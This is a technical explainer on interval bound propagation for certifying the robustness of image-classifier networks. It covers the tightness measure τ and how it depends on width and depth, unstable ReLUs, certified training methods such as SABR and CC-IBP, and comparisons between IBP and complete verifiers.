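Measuring looseness directly requires comparing the IBP box with the set of outputs the network can actually produce. Gowal and colleagues did this visually for a small network with two inputs and two outputs. They approximated the true output set by running the network on a dense sample of the input box, then drew the IBP box around it at several stages of training. The box was very loose at first and became tighter as training went on. Dense sampling is infeasible for images because they have too many input dimensions.

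Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, reduced the comparison to a number, the tightness τ, and showed how to compute it exactly for linear networks. They have since formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For a network with two affine layers and an input box of radius r, the previous section's rule gives

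true radius = |W₂W₁| r, IBP radius = |W₂||W₁| r,

and τ is the first divided by the second, separately for each output.

Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and let the output be h₁ − h₂, where

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The output equals 2x₂, so its true radius is 2. IBP gives h₁ and h₂ a radius of 2 each and adds these to get 4, so τ = 2/4 = 0.5. If the second neuron is instead h₂ = −x₁ − x₂, the output becomes 2x₁ + 2x₂, with a true radius of 4. IBP again computes 2 + 2 = 4, so τ = 1.

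IBP does the same arithmetic in both cases, and only the signs of the weights differ. In the first case, x₁ reaches the output through h₁ with weight +1 and through h₂ with weight −1. These contributions cancel in the network, but IBP adds their absolute values. In the second case, both routes from x₁ and both routes from x₂ have weight +1, so nothing cancels. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box for a two-layer linear network if and only if, for each input and output, all routes between them with nonzero weight have the same sign.

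For a linear network, τ is the same for every image and every ε. Let m be the margin of the unperturbed image and R the true radius of that margin. The network is robust against this wrong class if m > R, but IBP's radius is R/τ, so IBP proves robustness only if m > R/τ. Since R is proportional to ε, IBP can prove robustness only up to τ times the largest ε that the network withstands. If τ is 0.056 and the network withstands ε up to 8/255, IBP can prove robustness only up to about 0.45/255.

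A high τ doesn't imply a robust network, because τ doesn't measure the size of the margins. A network with a low τ can still be good. Mao, Balauca and Vechev certified networks with a complete verifier and found that, at small radii, those with the highest certified accuracy had τ close to 0.

For certification, one should compute τ for the margins rather than for the individual scores. In the earlier example with scores 3h + 1 and 2h, τ is 1 for both scores, but subtracting their separate bounds gives a loose bound on the margin. Mao and colleagues prove that a network is robust if and only if every margin is positive throughout the smallest box around the margins.

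Comparing papers also requires checking the notation, because τ has more than one meaning. Müller and colleagues use it for the radius of a small box inside the input box, and *CTBENCH* also uses it for the weight of the IBP term in a training loss.

### Random weights and the effect of depth

Before training, τ is small. Mao and colleagues consider a linear network with two layers and d neurons between them, whose weights come independently from normal distributions with mean zero. They obtain

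τ(d) = √π Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. For large d this is close to √(π/(2d)). It is about 0.125 for 100 hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500, which is nearly the width of the last hidden layer in CNN7. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves τ.

The square root comes from cancellation. There are d routes from an input to an output, one through each hidden neuron. IBP adds the absolute values of their weights, so its radius grows in proportion to d. In the network itself, the weights have random signs and mostly cancel, so the size of their sum typically grows in proportion to √d. The ratio therefore falls like √d/d = 1/√d.

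Depth has a much stronger effect. If the narrowest hidden layer of an L-layer linear network has d neurons, τ is at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, this bound is 0.056³, or less than 0.0002, so the IBP box is typically more than 5,000 times too wide. The true τ may be even smaller, since the proof groups the layers in pairs and ignores any cancellation between one pair and the next.

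In these results, τ is the average true radius divided by the average IBP radius, which generally differs from the average of the ratio over many random networks. The ratio for a particular network can be higher or lower than τ.

Rescaling the initial weights doesn't improve tightness. Multiplying W₁ by a constant c multiplies both |W₂W₁| and |W₂||W₁| by |c|, which cancels in the ratio, so the variance of the weights does not appear in the formula for τ(d). *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* chooses the variance so that the average width of the bounds stays the same from layer to layer. This prevents the bounds from exploding at the start of training, but the box remains just as oversized relative to the true outputs. Mao and colleagues tested networks with this initialization. As they added layers, τ fell exponentially while the loss computed from the IBP bounds improved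 slightly, so the loss alone would not have shown that the bounds were getting looser.

ReLUs raise τ in a random network. About half of them are off for any given input and contribute no routes, so the network behaves like a linear one with half as many hidden neurons. Since τ falls as one over the square root of the width, halving the width multiplies τ by √2. Mao and colleagues prove this for wide two-layer networks and measure factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, against a theoretical value of 1.414. They also find that τ changes with width and depth as predicted in untrained versions of CNN7.

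### Tightness in ReLU networks

Computing τ exactly is intractable for a large ReLU network, because finding the true output range is as hard as finding the minimum margin. Mao and colleagues therefore use a local version. They run the network on the unperturbed image and note which ReLUs are on. If no ReLU input is exactly zero, the on/off pattern stays the same in a small enough box around the image, and the network is affine there. Removing the neurons that are off leaves a linear network, to which the formula for τ applies. The result is the ratio of the rates at which the true box and the IBP box begin to grow as ε increases from zero.

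The true growth rate of an output is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient with respect to the input, which takes only one backward pass to compute. IBP's growth rate takes only one forward pass through the remaining neurons, with the weights replaced by their absolute values. τ has a separate value for each image and each output, so a single τ for a whole network summarizes many values.

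The two-neuron network shows how much local τ can differ between inputs. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs are on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, and local τ is 2/4 = 0.5. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, only h₁ is on, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, and local τ is 1. At x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs are off and neither box grows, so local τ is undefined.

The second of these points also shows how the local value can overstate tightness at larger ε. Up to ε = 0.25, neither ReLU changes state and IBP is exact, as the local value of 1 implies. At ε = 1, both ReLUs are unstable. The sum h₁ + h₂ ranges from 0 to 2.5, while IBP gives 0 to 4, so the actual τ is 0.625.

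Mao and colleagues measured this error on small three-layer convolutional networks, for which mixed-integer programming can still compute the true τ. They trained one MNIST network on PGD examples and another with IBP, both at ε = 0.05. For test radii up to 0.05, the average relative error of local τ was at most 0.5%. Beyond that it rose slowly, to 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, with a training radius of 0.005, the error stayed below 0.3% for the network trained on PGD examples, while local τ was consistently about 1.2% too high for the network trained with IBP.

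These errors are small, but the check covers a limited range of radii and networks. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is three times the largest value quoted. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the error remains low at ε = 0.01, which it describes as more than 8/255, but 8/255 is about 0.031. The networks are also much smaller than CNN7, and neither was trained in the ordinary way. Mao and colleagues justify using local τ on larger networks by noting that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii usually studied. Where many more neurons are unstable, local τ may still show whether the weights cancel near the image, but it is no longer a reliable estimate of τ for the whole box.

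### Counting unstable ReLUs

The share of unstable ReLUs is therefore worth reporting next to τ. Computing it takes hardly any extra work, since IBP already computes the input range of every ReLU and the user only has to count the ranges that straddle zero.

The number of unstable ReLUs is more informative about linear relaxation than about IBP, which also loses precision in the affine layers. Both Le and colleagues and *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks and their verification in Lean, attribute all of the looseness in linear relaxation to unstable ReLUs. So if τ is low and few ReLUs are unstable, it makes sense to try linear relaxation first. If τ is close to 1 and few ReLUs are unstable, no verifier can improve the bounds much.

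For complete verifiers, the number of unstable ReLUs matters more than their share, because each additional one can double the worst-case number of cases to check. In the large CIFAR-10 model of Gowal and colleagues, 1% of the hidden units is about 2,300. That may be few enough for local τ to be accurate, but it is far too many to search exhaustively, so whether a complete verifier finishes depends on how many of them it has to split.

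IBP's ranges are often too wide, so its count of unstable ReLUs is an upper limit on the number that actually change state within the box. The exact number is hard to compute, so Mao, Balauca and Vechev estimated it from below by running each network on 50 random points in the box and counting the ReLUs that changed state. For networks trained for certification, the result was very close to IBP's upper limit, so either figure is a good estimate. They don't report the same agreement for ordinary networks, where IBP's ranges are much wider and its count may be far too high. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, they found about a third as many unstable ReLUs in a network trained with IBP as in one trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

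A low count of unstable neurons can also have an undesirable cause. A ReLU that is off for every input in the box is stable, and *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* found that training with IBP tends to switch ReLUs off because this tightens the bounds. Too many dead ReLUs reduce the network's accuracy, so it makes sense to count always-on and always-off ReLUs separately. The count is useless for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calls a neuron stable only if its relaxation is exact over the whole input range. Two straight lines can't enclose a curve without leaving a gap, so every neuron whose input varies is unstable.

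## Checking how the network was trained

A user who knows how a network was trained can usually predict whether IBP will work, without computing τ or counting unstable ReLUs. Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. After training on PGD examples at 2/255, τ was 0.001, so near a typical image the IBP box was about 1,000 times as wide as it needed to be. After training on IBP bounds at the same radius, τ was 0.803 and the box was only about 25% wider than it needed to be. Methods that combine attacks with IBP bounds fall between these two. Where they fall depends on their settings, so anyone judging a certificate should ask for them.

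### The interval loss and its warm-up

A classifier usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an image with margins m_j is

ln(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j)).

The loss is close to zero if every margin is large and positive, and it grows quickly once a margin turns negative. Interval training replaces each margin with IBP's lower bound on it. Because the loss rises as margins fall, this gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the box. PGD training uses the loss at the worst point the attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst loss in the box.

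In the two-neuron network with the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, the margin is 2.5 at the centre of the box and 0.5 at the worst point, while IBP's lower bound is −1.5. With two classes, the corresponding losses are 0.08, 0.47 and 1.70. PGD training would minimise a loss of at most 0.47, while interval training would minimise the loss of 1.70.

IBP consists of matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, so training software can compute how the bounds change with each weight and adjust the weights by gradient steps. An IBP training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*.

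Training at the full radius from the start tends to fail. The bounds of an untrained network are so wide that training can diverge or get stuck in a useless solution. Researchers therefore begin with ε = 0, where the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, and raise ε gradually to its target. Earlier methods also shifted the weight from one loss to the other during this phase. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* gives the formula as

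(1 − κ) × clean loss + κ × IBP loss,

where the clean loss is the loss without perturbation and κ rises steadily from 0 to either 0.5 or 1. A final value of 0.5 keeps half the weight on clean accuracy until the end of training.

The warm-up used to be long, and in one schedule for a variant of CROWN-IBP it took 900 of the 2,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* used only 160 passes in total and dropped κ. It combined the starting weights and batch normalisation from the previous section with two penalties during the warm-up, one for layers whose bounds are much wider than the input box and one for an imbalance between always-on and always-off ReLUs. The network reached a certified error of 65.03% at 8/255, lower than any earlier result on the same architecture. Mao and colleagues adopted this recipe, so their comparison of training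 methods avoids the instability of the older recipes.

### How the loss makes the bounds tighter

IBP's lower bound on a margin is roughly the margin of the unperturbed image minus the radius of the output box. Training can therefore reduce the loss by raising the margin or by shrinking the radius. Making all the weights smaller shrinks both the radius and the margin, while removing cancellation shrinks only the radius.

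Suppose an input reaches an output along two routes with weights 3 and −1. Its total effect on the output is 2, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 4. If training changes the weights to 2 and 0, or to 1 and 1, the network computes the same function and IBP gets 2. Weight that cancels between routes widens the box without affecting the output, so the loss pushes the weaker route towards zero or towards the sign of the stronger one.

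Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear networks of any depth. They show that a small gradient step that reduces the difference between the IBP loss and the clean loss cannot reduce τ. Their strong assumptions are that τ is the same for every pair of input and output, and that a change in the weights affects the true output radius much less, in relative terms, than the IBP radius. The theorem also leaves out the effect of reducing the clean loss, which training does at the same time and which may lower τ.

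Their experiments with ReLU networks agree with it, though. They trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at many radii, from 0.00001 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. With interval training, τ rose with the training radius until it reached 0.98. PGD training hardly changed τ at any radius. Attacks find particular points with high loss, but training on those points doesn't push the network to remove cancellation between routes.

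### The price of exact bounds

The condition for exact bounds in a two-layer linear network is that all routes between each input and each output agree in sign. This is hard to meet because the routes share weights. Take two inputs, two outputs and one hidden neuron, with no weight equal to zero. Four routes run through the neuron, and each of its four weights lies on two of them. The product of the four routes is positive because it contains every weight twice, so an even number of the routes must be negative. If IBP is exact, each input's total effect on an output has the same sign as the routes between them, so an even number of the four total effects must also be negative.

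So for any two outputs, either every input moves both in the same direction or every input moves them in opposite directions. If brightening either of two pixels raises the score for "cat", then the two pixels must either both raise the score for "dog" or both lower it. The network can't use one pixel as evidence for both animals and the other pixel to tell them apart.

A network with d inputs and d outputs has d² such signs. A designer who wants exact bounds can choose only 2d − 1 of them freely. For instance, choosing one row and one column of the table of signs determines the rest. With ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 signs out of 100. Mao and colleagues note that the conditions get stricter in deeper networks, because more routes have to agree in sign.

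No two-layer linear network whose weights are all nonzero can compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ with exact bounds, since exactly one of the four effects of inputs on outputs is negative. But if one hidden neuron copies x₁ and another copies x₂, the other first-layer weights are zero and only one route connects each input with each output, so nothing can cancel and IBP is exact. In a ReLU network, neurons that are off also remove routes, and different neurons can be off for different images. The sign condition is therefore less restrictive for ReLU networks than for linear ones, though it still shows why tight bounds and accuracy conflict.

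### Losses that mix attacks with interval bounds

Interval training removes more cancellation from a network than is necessary when a strong verifier will check it. Later methods therefore use a weaker form of interval training and rely on the verifier to tighten the bounds that remain loose.

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole input box. The small box has radius λε, where λ lies between 0 and 1. A PGD attack finds the adversarial example, and SABR then moves the centre of the small box just far enough inwards for it to fit inside the full one. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.4. If the attack sets the pixel to 0.6, the centre moves to 0.56 and the small box covers the range from 0.52 to 0.60.

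The loss on the small box is no longer an upper limit on the worst loss in the full box, because a worse point may lie outside the small box. Later certificates are still valid because the verifier always checks the full box.

A smaller box reduces the pressure on the weights by more than the factor λ suggests. Müller and colleagues found that most affine layers multiply the radius by between 10 and 100. ReLU layers reduce this growth, especially for a small box, because most inactive ReLUs stay inactive across the whole box and pass on no width. With a very large box, nearly every ReLU is unstable and passes on half its input width on average.

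CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, both from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keep the full box but give it less weight. CC-IBP blends the margins before computing the loss:

blended margin = (1 − α) × margin at the adversarial example + α × IBP's lower bound.

MTL-IBP computes the two losses separately and then blends them. In the two-neuron example, the margin at the worst point is 0.5 and IBP's bound is −1.5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP uses a margin of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, for a loss of 0.55. MTL-IBP's loss is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70 = 0.60. Both methods amount to adversarial training at α = 0 and to interval training at α = 1.

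SABR has the same property, with λ in the role of α. The paper calls such losses expressive and argues that this adjustable range matters more than the exact formula. It also found that approximating the true worst-case loss more closely doesn't necessarily produce a better network. The best α depends on the verifier that will check the result. A weak verifier needs a network trained with a large α, while a strong one can handle a network trained with a small α, which is more accurate. If the developers tuned α for a complete verifier, IBP alone can be expected to give a poor result.

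IBP-R, from *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, relies on IBP even less. It trains on adversarial examples from a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the verifier will check, which leaves some slack. It then adds a penalty for each unstable ReLU, equal to the area of the triangle in its linear relaxation. For an input range [ℓ, u] this area is −ℓu/2, so the penalty is 2 for the range [−2, 2] and 0.1 for [−0.1, 2]. The method takes ℓ and u from IBP, but the loss includes no IBP bound on the margins. It also drops the penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds, since there is then no robustness to prove.

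COLT is a useful comparison because it does not use IBP. It trains the network in stages, one layer after another. At each stage it freezes the earlier layers, encloses their possible outputs in a zonotope (a shape that, unlike a box, keeps linear dependencies between neurons), and searches the zonotope for adversarial points on which to train the remaining layers. This procedure is slow, and IBP-R took less than a third of the time at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

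### Tightness and accuracy on one network

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on the four-layer convolutional network that COLT and IBP-R use. An asterisk marks figures they took from the literature.

| Training method | ε | τ | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4%* | 60.7%* |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2%* | 62.0%* |
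| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7%* | 26.7%* |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4%* | 27.9%* |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, accuracy without perturbation falls each time τ rises. It is 18 percentage points lower with interval training than with PGD training at 2/255, and 27 points lower at 8/255. Some of this accuracy is lost in gaining robustness at a larger radius, but at 8/255 interval training is also 6 points less accurate without perturbation than SABR, even though their certified accuracy is almost the same.

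Certified accuracy doesn't follow τ in the same way. At 2/255, the interval-trained network has the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy, almost 11 points below IBP-R. At 8/255, the two networks with a τ of at least 0.95 have the highest certified accuracy. Small differences are weak evidence because the figures come from different verifiers. Mao and colleagues allowed their verifier 200 seconds per image in this experiment, while IBP-R's own evaluation allowed up to 1,800. On the larger CNN7, where they verified both methods themselves, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.8% for SABR and 60.9% for IBP-R.

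Two further experiments support the pattern. In the three-layer networks, the tightness gained from interval training lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 and raised it at radii of 0.01 and above (2/255 is about 0.008 and 8/255 about 0.031). When Mao and colleagues reduced SABR's λ on CNN7 at 2/255, accuracy and certified accuracy both improved until λ reached 0.4, when τ was already below 0.5.

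A network doesn't need tight IBP bounds to be robust, since a strong verifier may prove that the true margins are positive even when the IBP box is several times too wide. In that case, training harder to shrink the box restricts the weights without yielding more certificates. At a large radius, the true output box is already large compared with the margins, which leaves a verifier less room for error, so networks with tighter IBP bounds do better.

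The name of the training method is not enough to predict how well IBP will do, since SABR's τ is 0.182 at one radius and 0.950 at the other. Mao and colleagues found that τ depends mainly on the radius of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself. A user therefore needs to know both the training radius and λ or α. If the developers used interval training at the radius to be certified, IBP is a sensible first verifier and may be enough. With a τ of 0.033, as for IBP-R at 2/255, IBP can prove robustness only up to roughly 3% of the radius that the network withstands, so running it alone is almost pointless.

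### Wider and deeper networks

Mao and colleagues found that wider networks trained with IBP-based methods had higher certified accuracy in nearly every setting, even though τ falls as layers get wider in a network with random weights. Doubling the width of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 raised the certified accuracy of IBP-R from 60.9% to 62.0%, of SABR from 62.8% to 63.3%, and of interval training from 55.9% to 56.2%. The one exception was interval training at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.2% to 34.0%.

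The effect was much larger in a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers. Increasing the width from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9%, although τ fell from 0.871 to 0.803. The wider network was still the better choice because its margins outweighed the extra looseness in its bounds.

They explain the need for width with a simple linear model. Many image collections have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, so a network could compress d pixel values into k numbers and recover the image perfectly. But a box around the image grows in the process. With random directions and large d, IBP multiplies its radius by about 0.64k, and even the smallest possible box grows by a factor proportional to √k. For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. If k equals d, the layer can copy its inputs and the box doesn't grow.

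Extra depth is less useful. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. Before training, τ falls exponentially with depth, so training has to impose more constraints on a deeper network to tighten its bounds. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because it was measured on the training images.

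### Whether accurate networks with exact bounds can exist

The accuracy cost might be a limitation of training, or it might be unavoidable. Mao and colleagues cite two theoretical results, both by Baader, Mirman and Vechev, that seem to give opposite answers. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) shows that ReLU networks certifiable by IBP can approximate continuous functions to any precision. *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that IBP cannot precisely approximate functions with points of non-invertibility. These are points around which different inputs give the same output, such as the lowest point of a valley.

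The function |x| on [−1, 1] shows how both can be true. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the whole interval, IBP bounds each term by [0, 1] and their sum by [0, 2], although |x| never exceeds 1. The upper bound is loose because IBP again ignores the dependency between the terms, which are never both positive.

A larger network can compute the same function with much better bounds. Divide the heights from 0 to 1 into ten slices of 0.1 each. For the slice that starts at height s, a few neurons compute

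min(0.1, ReLU(x − s) + ReLU(−x − s)),

and the last layer adds up the ten results. The sum is still exactly |x|. But no slice can exceed 0.1, so IBP's upper bound on the whole interval is now 1, which is exact. On any smaller interval within [−1, 1], the upper bound is at most 0.05 too high, and thinner slices would reduce this error further at the price of more neurons.

The error never disappears completely. On [−0.01, 0.01], only the lowest slice is active, and IBP gives an upper bound of 0.02 instead of 0.01. However thin the slices are, a small enough interval around zero has a τ of 0.5.

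If a designer first fixes an acceptable error, a network can meet it on every box, but for a function with a valley like this one, no choice of slices makes the bounds exact on every box. The first result is more relevant to certification, because a small fixed error does no harm where the margins are larger than the error. However, it guarantees only that such a network exists, not that it is of practical size or that gradient training would find it. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that the networks people obtain by certified training are far from this theoretical limit.

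### Why tighter relaxations often train worse

For years, experiments mostly found that training on tighter bounds produced worse networks, although it should produce better ones if loose bounds impose unnecessary constraints. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. To compare tightness, they took an ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images each relaxation certified at each ε, and calculated the area under each curve, which is larger for a tighter relaxation.

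| Relaxation used in training | Area under the curve | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox treats unstable ReLUs as IBP does but keeps exact linear expressions for everything else. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation always gives tighter bounds than another, as hBox does compared with IBP, its best possible certified accuracy is at least as high. With the weights that maximize IBP-certified accuracy, hBox certifies at least as many images as IBP does. Training with hBox still certified 3 points less, so the difference must come from the search for good weights.

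They trace it to two properties of the loss. The first is continuity. CROWN switches the slope of its lower line from 0 to 1 when u passes |ℓ|. For an input range [−2, u], the ReLU's lower bound drops from 0 to −2 as soon as u passes 2. A tiny change in one weight can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. CROWN-IBP has the same problem in its final step.

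hBox jumps when a ReLU becomes stable. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − z, with z in the range [ℓ, 4], and a second neuron that is always on carries z forward. If ℓ is slightly negative, hBox replaces ReLU(z) with the range [0, 4], loses the link to z, and gets a lower bound of −4. Once ℓ reaches zero, it keeps ReLU(z) as z, the two terms cancel, and the bound is 0. IBP has no such jumps, because the end points max(0, ℓ) and max(0, u) change smoothly or bend, but never break.

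The second property is sensitivity, or how strongly and irregularly the bounds react to changes in the weights. The slope of DeepZ's lines, u/(u − ℓ), changes continuously, so discontinuity can't explain its poor result. But ℓ and u depend on the weights of all earlier layers, and each layer adds more such ratios. The loss becomes a complicated function of the weights, and its gradient reliably predicts how the loss will change only over very short steps. IBP's bounds depend on the weights in a much simpler way.

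Jovanović and colleagues also modified the existing relaxations to remove these faults, and found that fixing one property often damaged another. Their explanation fits the results well, but it doesn't isolate each cause because the relaxations differ in several respects at once. The paradox need not always hold, and more recent researchers have tried to smooth the loss so that training can benefit from tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

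### Learning from teachers that resist certification

Networks trained on PGD examples are more accurate than certifiable ones and withstand attacks better, but verifiers can prove very little about them. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) uses them as teachers. He first trains a CNN7 on PGD examples, then trains a second CNN7, the student, with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the distance between the two networks' last hidden layers.

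The penalty follows the same logic as CC-IBP. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the method blends the student's value at an adversarial example with IBP's lower and upper bounds, using the same weight α. The two blended values form a range, and the penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of that range. A small penalty means that the student's neurons stay close to the teacher's even under perturbation.

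These are De Palma's averages over six training runs:

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, CC-IBP alone | Accuracy with teacher | Certified, CC-IBP alone | Certified with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

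The student is more accurate in every setting. Its certified accuracy rises by about a point or less, and at 8/255 the gain is within the variation between runs. Improving both is still notable, because most changes to the training settings raise one and lower the other. It seems that some of the accuracy lost in certified training can be recovered without making the network harder to verify. An ordinarily trained teacher worked less well, so the teacher's robustness matters as well as its accuracy.

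De Palma also ran a complete verifier on the teachers and students, using the first 500 test images of each dataset and allowing up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3% of all test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the sample. The student withstood the attacks on 70.7%, and the verifier certified 64.4%. At 8/255, it certified none of the sample for the teacher and 35.8% for the student. On TinyImageNet, it certified 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student, so a network trained on PGD examples can still be certified on some images at a very small radius. Teacher and student have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference in any of these pairs.

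## What stronger verifiers add to networks trained on interval bounds

When a network is trained on IBP bounds at a radius that is large for its dataset, a complete verifier can certify few examples that IBP cannot. The most direct evidence comes from Gowal and colleagues, who ran IBP and an exact solver on the same networks over whole test sets. The solver used mixed-integer programming and fell back on a linear program when it reached the ten-minute limit.

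### IBP and an exact solver on the same networks

The last column of this table gives the error under a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random starts. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers and has about 26,000 test images, while the other two test sets have 10,000 each.

| Dataset | ε | IBP error | Solver error | Gap in points | Gap as share of IBP error | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
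| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 | 23.6% | 2.11% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 | 1.1% | 3.90% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 | 1.9% | 6.12% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 | 0.9% | 10.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 | 10.6% | 45.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 | 0.7% | 65.23% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 | 4.4% | 32.46% |

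The solver lowers the certified error by less than half a percentage point in four of the seven rows. The largest reduction is on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the solver proves 590 more images robust than IBP does. IBP certifies 88% of the images the solver certifies in that row, and at least 97% in every other row.

On MNIST at 0.1, the solver adds only 69 certificates to the 9,708 that IBP already has, but these cover almost a quarter of the images IBP left uncertified. The gain is too small to matter for average certified accuracy, but it would save almost a quarter of the work for someone who has to examine every uncertified image by hand.

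The table's MNIST results at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 almost certainly describe one network tested at three radii, because they all come from training at 0.4 and share a clean error (the error without perturbation) of 1.66%. The result at 0.1 comes from a network trained at 0.2.

The 8/255 network needed an additional loss on PGD examples to reach 68.44%, according to Zhang and colleagues, who asked the team directly. Without that loss, the error was 73.52% by IBP and 72.91% by the solver. The gap was 0.61 points without the loss and 0.48 with it, so the loss doesn't explain why the gap is small.

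At 2/255, how good the training method looks depends on the verifier. Gowal and colleagues compared their interval-trained network with one trained on a linear relaxation, the convex adversarial polytope. The two networks were practically equal, with certified errors of 49.98% and 49.96% from the solver and errors of 45.09% and 45.11% under the attack. Certifying the interval-trained network with IBP alone would have put it six points behind.

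### What the time limit may hide

The solver's error includes images on which it ran out of time, so the true robust error lies somewhere between it and the attack error. Subtracting each from the IBP error gives a range for the number of proofs that IBP really misses:

| Dataset | ε | Proofs the solver found | Most that any verifier could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.69 points | 0.81 points |
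| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.16 | 2.09 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.13 | 4.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.90 | 10.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.48 | 3.21 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 1.75 | 6.89 |

The range is narrow for MNIST at 0.1 but wide at 0.4. At 0.4, PGD finds no adversarial example for 454 images that the solver counts as errors. The solver may have found adversarial examples that PGD missed, in which case IBP's bounds are nearly as good as exact ones. Or it may have run out of time, in which case IBP could be failing to certify several hundred robust images. The timeout counts that Gowal and colleagues give as an example come from small networks trained by another method, so they don't show which explanation is right.

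For larger networks, only an upper limit on the gain from a stronger verifier is available. The same team trained a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and found a complete solver too slow to run on it. At a perturbation radius of 1/255, IBP certified 6.13% of the images, and 9.12% withstood the attack. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 3 percentage points, which would increase the number of certified images by almost half.

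### Measurements with newer verifiers

Müller and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by running MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines branch-and-bound with multi-neuron relaxations, on networks that other teams had published. The table shows their results on the full CIFAR-10 test set next to the certified accuracy first reported for each method. It includes COLT, which trains on zonotopes instead of IBP bounds, for comparison.

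| Training method | ε | First reported | MN-BaB | Attack accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.30% | 35.43% | 0.13 points |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 33.06% | 33.18% | 33.33% | 0.15 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 53.97% | 58.19% | 59.58% | 1.39 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 27.5% | 27.60% | 31.81% | 4.21 |
| COLT | 2/255 | 60.5% | 61.02% | 66.17% | 5.15 |

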